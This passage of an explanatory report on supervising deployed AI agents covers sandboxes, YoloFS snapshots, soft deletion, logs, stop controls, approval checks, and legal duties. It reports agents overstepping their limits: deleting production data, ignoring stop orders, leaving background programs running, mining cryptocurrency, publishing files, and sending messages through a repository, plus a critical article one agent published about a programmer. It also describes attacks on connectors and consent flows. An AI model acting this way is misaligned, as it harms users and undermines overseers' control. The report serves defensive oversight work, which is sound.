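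Two of the six harnesses in the study turn a sandbox on by default, and both offer to rerun a blocked command outside it. Three leave the sandbox off until the user enables it, and one has none. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex 11 routine-looking commands that would have secretly damaged files, the sandbox blocked each one, and Codex then asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The user would have seen the command but not the damage it would do. In such cases the sandbox only leads to another approval prompt, which has the same weaknesses that experiments have found in other approval prompts.

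A network limit can send all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that blocks forbidden destinations. Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends one for harnesses that run on servers. Cloud machines often have an internal address that returns credentials to any program that requests them. A malicious connector can give the harness this address during sign-in, and the proxy should block the connection. The guidance warns that checking where a website's name leads before connecting is not enough, because an attacker can point the name to a harmless address during the check and an internal one afterwards.

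Letting an agent connect only to listed sites is stricter, but programming tools download components from many sites, so a short list breaks ordinary work. A long list probably includes sites such as GitHub, where an agent can publish a secret or contact strangers. The limit also has to be in force, and nobody had checked this for Irregular's tests, which were supposed to have no internet access.

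Connectors that run on the user's own computer have the same privileges as the harness, and a sandbox that covers only the agent's shell commands doesn't contain them. MCP's guidance recommends that harnesses sandbox these connectors too.

### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Limits on access can't prevent damage to files the agent is supposed to edit. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to make that damage reversible. YoloFS is a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that sits between the agent and the real files.

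**Staging.** When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file and changes only the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as missing but leaves the original in place. The agent sees the project as if the changes had happened.

**Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

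Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS checks access to sensitive files before it happens. For each folder, the user can allow access, block it, make the folder read-only, or require approval for every access or only for changes. If a program run during a project build tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the name of the key file. If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

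At the end of the session, the user reviews all the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files. The agent can't apply the changes, approve its own requests or change the access rules.

Programmers use Git to reverse changes, but Git tracks only selected files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on the 11 commands that secretly damaged files. In one task, a command meant to tidy the layout of some code also deleted two documents. The agent saw the deletions in the list, returned to the previous snapshot and then found the cause in the script. It corrected the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks, though it had not been told to look for it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10.

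In the other three tasks, the agent noticed the changes but accepted them as normal. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be an ordinary part of publishing a program. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the change. But the experiment had no human reviewers, and a user might have found the same explanation convincing. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than among hundreds of changed files.

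A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over plain Claude Code was inside the project folder, where interruptions fell from 0.8 per task to none. The difference was small for files elsewhere (0.9 and 1.1). Codex did as well without YoloFS because its sandbox also allows changes inside the project, but the sandbox can't reverse them.

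The count of interruptions includes permission requests but not the final review. If a user reviewed the changes after each of these short tasks, YoloFS would take more of their attention than plain Claude Code. In a session with hundreds of commands, one review at the end would add very little. The simulated user approved every request, so the test measures how often YoloFS requests permission but not how well people would judge those requests.

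YoloFS slowed file operations very little, but it runs only on Linux. It also protects only files, so it can't reverse a command the agent sends to a remote database.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

A service can make deletions reversible through soft deletion, which hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects in March 2025 (Railway, 2025). Volumes deleted through the API, which scripts and agents use, had no such protection until after the PocketOS loss. Railway announced that change on 1 May 2026 (Railway, 2026). A deployer should therefore test whether the waiting period applies to deletions made through the interface its agent uses.

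Soft deletion helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour wait ends on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Soft deletion also doesn't cover every way to lose data. One Railway customer lost the contents of a database without losing the volume. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its soft deletion can't restore stored files once someone has deleted the project that contained them. An agent that has permission to delete files but not projects can't bypass the safeguard this way.

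### Actions that nobody can undo

Leaked secrets made up 17% of the damage in the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, and neither snapshots nor soft deletion can undo a leak. A deployer can replace a leaked key, but can't make a customer's address private again. Nor can it take back an email that someone has read. If the lamp shop refunds £120 instead of £60, it can ask the customer to return the difference, but she may refuse or have already spent it.

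For such actions, the delay has to come beforehand. The shop could hold every refund until 5 p.m. and let staff cancel any that look wrong. Staff could then catch the second £60 refund, but every customer with a valid claim would wait longer for her money. Holding only refunds above £50 would spare some customers the wait, but mistaken refunds of £50 or less would be paid without review.

### Logs and alerts

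A log lets a deployer find out what happened, provided the agent can't edit it. The safest copy is therefore one that the outside service keeps or that the harness sends to a system where the agent has no account.

The log also needs to show who made each request. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, when a connector forwards a harness's token to another service, that service's log may show the wrong source. Refused requests are worth recording too, because they show what an agent tried to do. YoloFS records blocked accesses and changes to the access rules.

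Most agents' logs are too long for anyone to read, so deployers need automatic alerts. Alerts on single actions miss harm spread over several steps. Before the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent searched through unrelated files and then made a request with an unfamiliar token. Programmers' tools read files and use tokens all day, but a program could recognise that sequence. It would need to hold the request until a person had looked at it, because an alert that only sent an email would have come too late.

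It is hard to choose which sequences of actions to stop. If a rule pauses the agent after five deletions in a minute, an agent that deletes four a minute can empty a folder without triggering it. A stricter rule would interrupt ordinary cleaning up. Rose recommends comparing each agent with a baseline of its own normal behaviour, but ITPro's article reports no test of this. On the live internet, AISI's alarm went off only after data had left.

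### A stop control outside the agent's channel

Summer Yue's typed orders didn't stop her OpenClaw agent. A stop control therefore has to work without relying on the model, and the responsible person has to be able to use it from wherever they are likely to be.

Ending the harness may not be enough, because an agent can leave background programs running, as one did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. The control has to stop everything the agent started, and close the agent's accounts at outside services in case one of its programs survives. Closing the accounts is much easier if the agent has its own identity. If it shares a key with the shop's checkout, cancelling the key also stops the shop from taking payments.

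Some services check a token without contacting the server that issued it, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. If tokens expire ten minutes after they are issued, a cancelled one can work for at most another ten minutes. A stop control also can't recall a request that a service has already accepted.

### Approval that an agent cannot inherit

Many companies require a second person to approve a large payment or a change to a live system. An agent that works with an approver's login can give this approval itself. To prevent this, the service should accept approval only from a different account, and the agent should never hold a credential for that account. Each approval should also cover only one exact action. If a manager approves a £60 refund on order 4417, the payment service should refuse a £120 refund on the same order.

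MCP doesn't provide such a check. When an agent lacks a permission, the harness can request a token with more permissions, but according to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, this process doesn't test how recently a person proved they were present. A separate internet standard does, but MCP hasn't adopted it. The service or connector has to add the check, for example by requiring the manager to touch a physical security key.

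An approval can also give access to a party the user never approved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance describes an attack on connectors that use a single identity for all their users' applications. A user approves the connector once, and the outside service records the approval in her browser. An attacker then registers an application with the connector and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the service recognises the connector and skips the consent page, and the attacker's application gets access to her account. MCP requires such connectors to ask for consent separately for each application.

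A security key guarantees that the agent didn't approve its own request, but the manager who holds the key could still approve a dangerous command. Professional testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

### Costs and evidence

Setting up these limits takes more work as the number of agents grows. If a company has ten agents that each use four services in two environments, it needs 80 credentials, each with its own scopes and expiry date. Staff under pressure will be tempted to create one broad key instead. Suppliers can reduce this work by offering a narrow token first, but Railway did not do this on its token page.

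Limits also make agents less useful. An agent without access to the live site's logs can't diagnose a fault that occurs only on that site. Soft deletion also delays deletions that people want, including those a customer requests for privacy.

There is little evidence of how much harm these limits prevent in live use. The tests of YoloFS used prepared projects. Zhou and colleagues counted flaws in live connectors but didn't measure how often anyone lost data through them. Railway's announcement of delayed deletion gives no count of the volumes customers have recovered since. To measure the benefit, a hosting company could publish how many deletions agents request and how many its customers reverse.

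A deployer can check the technical limits it sets on an agent more easily than it can check a model's judgement. An employee can take the agent's token and try to delete a database in a copy of the live environment. If the service refuses, it should refuse the same request from the agent, whatever the agent has read or forgotten. A single refusal from a model is much weaker evidence, because the model might answer differently next time. The employee should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes its software or someone issues a new token.

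## Legal and contractual duties to supervise

Few laws require a company to test or monitor its agent. When the model, harness, connector and workflow belong to different parties, the duty to supervise depends on what the agent does, where it operates and what its suppliers agreed to. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules, but only for "high-risk" systems. Other agents fall under voluntary guidance, general liability law and the suppliers' terms.

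### The EU AI Act

Suppose a software company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses it to hire nurses. The agent runs on another company's model and reads applications through a third company's connector. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name, and the hospital is the "deployer".

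Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, overriding its results and stopping it safely. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify some for the hospital to carry out. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, though awareness alone may not prevent it. The Article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

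Article 25 requires the provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the provider will receive. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, which requires model contract terms for these agreements to be free of charge. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt, so the maker of a free and open-source connector may not need an agreement with the provider. The hospital isn't a party to these agreements and may never see them.

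A deployer can also become a provider. If the hospital adapts a general office agent to rank applicants, it has changed the agent's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must normally help, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the hospital would have the provider's duties without much of the information it needs to carry them out.

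Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that if using the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the hospital must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

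The hospital must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, which is longer than it took to detect the Medicare access. But this duty covers only logs the hospital controls, and the model company may hold the records that best explain a mistake.

An organisation can appear to comply without supervising anything. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what they can decide, when they should intervene, whom they should alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

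These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many coding and office agents will remain outside these rules after both dates. The lamp shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, and neither were the agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. Consumer rights and data protection laws still apply to such agents, but these three Articles would not have required anyone to supervise them.

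### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. IMDA asks them to limit an agent's tools and access before launch, and to divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and outside vendors. They should require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regularly check that this oversight still works. Users should know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

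The framework would let the lamp shop choose an amount above which refunds need approval. IMDA doesn't expect a person to watch everything, because it considers continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale.

IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) lists new guidance on agents' identities, control of changes, and monitoring of agents that use outside tools. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

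In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of how services can identify agents and limit their access. In a February concept paper, its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (2026), asked how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and received more than 600 responses.

NIST then published ten principles in a blog post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and the agent should leave a record it cannot alter. People should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet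 every principle, and it has yet to publish the practice guide with example systems.

Separate guidance from NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA covers access tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that cloud providers should issue tokens securely and protect the keys that sign them, while customers should review permissions and configure the service. Both have to cooperate when someone steals a token, as the Salesloft theft required. The guidance is written mainly for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and ordinary API keys are outside its main scope.

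None of this work is binding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and buyers demand, so parts of them may eventually end up in a deployer's contracts.

NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have also issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, so they don't cover a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave organisations exposed when agents attack them. As an executive at a security vendor, he may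 have a commercial interest in this argument, but OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare access supports his concern.

### What courts and contracts decide

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

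The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. It awarded him about C$651 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

If the lamp shop's agent wrongly promised a customer £120, the shop would find it hard to blame the agent. But the decision has limited reach, because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and because the chatbot gave wrong information rather than moving money or deleting data. The tribunal also didn't decide whether the airline could recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier.

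How much a deployer can recover from a supplier depends largely on the contract. Hua and colleagues report that Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 set the same limit. If the lamp shop pays its model supplier £300 a month, it could usually recover at most £3,600, even if the agent causes a £50,000 loss. The shop would also have to prove that the supplier was liable.

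The customer can therefore claim from the shop, while the shop may recover little from its suppliers. This gives deployers a financial reason to supervise their agents even where no law requires it. A large company may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues propose another way to pay for losses. The company supplying an agent would make specific promises about the agent's behaviour and set aside money to back them. For example, it might promise the lamp shop that the agent will never send a refund above £100 without approval. It would deposit £5,000 and set a payout of £500 for each valid claim.

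A program on a blockchain, a shared record that the supplier cannot alter, holds the deposit and a fingerprint of the promise. If the agent breaks the promise, the shop files a claim and puts down a smaller sum, which it loses if the claim fails. The supplier then has three days to send the session's records to an independent verifier. If they show an unapproved refund of £120, the shop receives £500. The shop also receives £500 if the supplier sends nothing or has changed the records, so the supplier gains nothing by withholding evidence.

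Despite its name, the scheme resembles a security deposit more than ordinary insurance, because no insurer spreads losses across many customers. The payout is also fixed in advance, so the shop would receive £500 whether a wrong refund cost it £60 or £50,000. Ten valid claims would empty the deposit, and later claimants would have to wait for more money to be added. A dishonest supplier could also empty it by making its own agent break the promise and claiming the payouts. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how to price the promises.

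Running costs are low, at under one US cent per session for the blockchain records. Detection is a bigger problem than cost. In simulated customer service, the program found a violation in only 16% to 19% of the runs that contained one, depending on the model. With more structured records, that share rose to between 58% and 63%.

Hua and colleagues also examined nine reported incidents. A suitable promise could have covered the Replit deletion, provided the harness recorded the database command and any approval. It could also have covered an agent that sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Other incidents would have been difficult or impossible to cover:

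| Incident | Obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|
| A GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran a command that deleted files in a user's home folder | The record shows the command but not which files it will delete |
| Alibaba's ROME agent opened an unauthorised connection and mined cryptocurrency | The scheme would miss both actions if they happened inside a shell command |
| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public website | The current software cannot extract the destination from arbitrary code |
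| OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a software repository | The repository was a permitted destination, so only a ban on writing to it would have helped |
| An agent published a critical article about a programmer who had rejected its code | A program cannot decide whether an article is defamatory |

Fuller records could make claims possible in most of these cases, but not in the case of the article. The scheme also pays only people registered for the session, so it would have paid nothing to the gym member whom another person's agent removed from a waiting list.

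### Whether to require approval of every action

Supporters of mandatory approval can argue that it makes accountability clear. If a person must approve each refund, the shop knows who made every decision, and that person can't later deny it. A regulator can also easily check whether an approval exists. A more flexible rule lets the deployer decide which actions are risky, and a company that wants to save money may classify very few actions that way.

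The main objection to requiring human approval is that people stop reading the requests. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one just to make them stop. An approval given this way does not prove that anyone made a decision. NIST adds that attackers can use an agent's requests for input to obtain passwords, so more prompts can create new risks.

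Approval also takes time. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each of 200 requests a day, she spends 100 minutes approving them. If she had to approve only the ten largest refunds, she could spend several minutes on each and still save more than an hour.

The disagreement depends partly on the purpose of approval. A signature on every action establishes who approved it, even if that person didn't read it. But it can shift blame to an employee who had neither the time nor the information to judge the request. If the purpose is to prevent harm, Anthropic's experiment with professional testers is evidence against relying on routine approval prompts.

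A person could instead approve a plan before the agent starts, which NIST mentions as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so they may read plans more closely. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan when it meets an unexpected obstacle, so the harness would need to compare each action with the plan and ask for approval again when they differ.

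IMDA's approach of requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly checking the reviewers is easier to defend than requiring approval for everything. The checks are essential because nobody has shown that people review well when prompts are rare. Each month, the lamp shop could add 20 fake refund requests that break its policy to the queue, without letting any of them run. If the reviewer approved five, her estimated miss rate would be 25%, with a plausible range from about 9% to 49%. The shop would learn more about its oversight from even this rough estimate than from signed approvals for every action.
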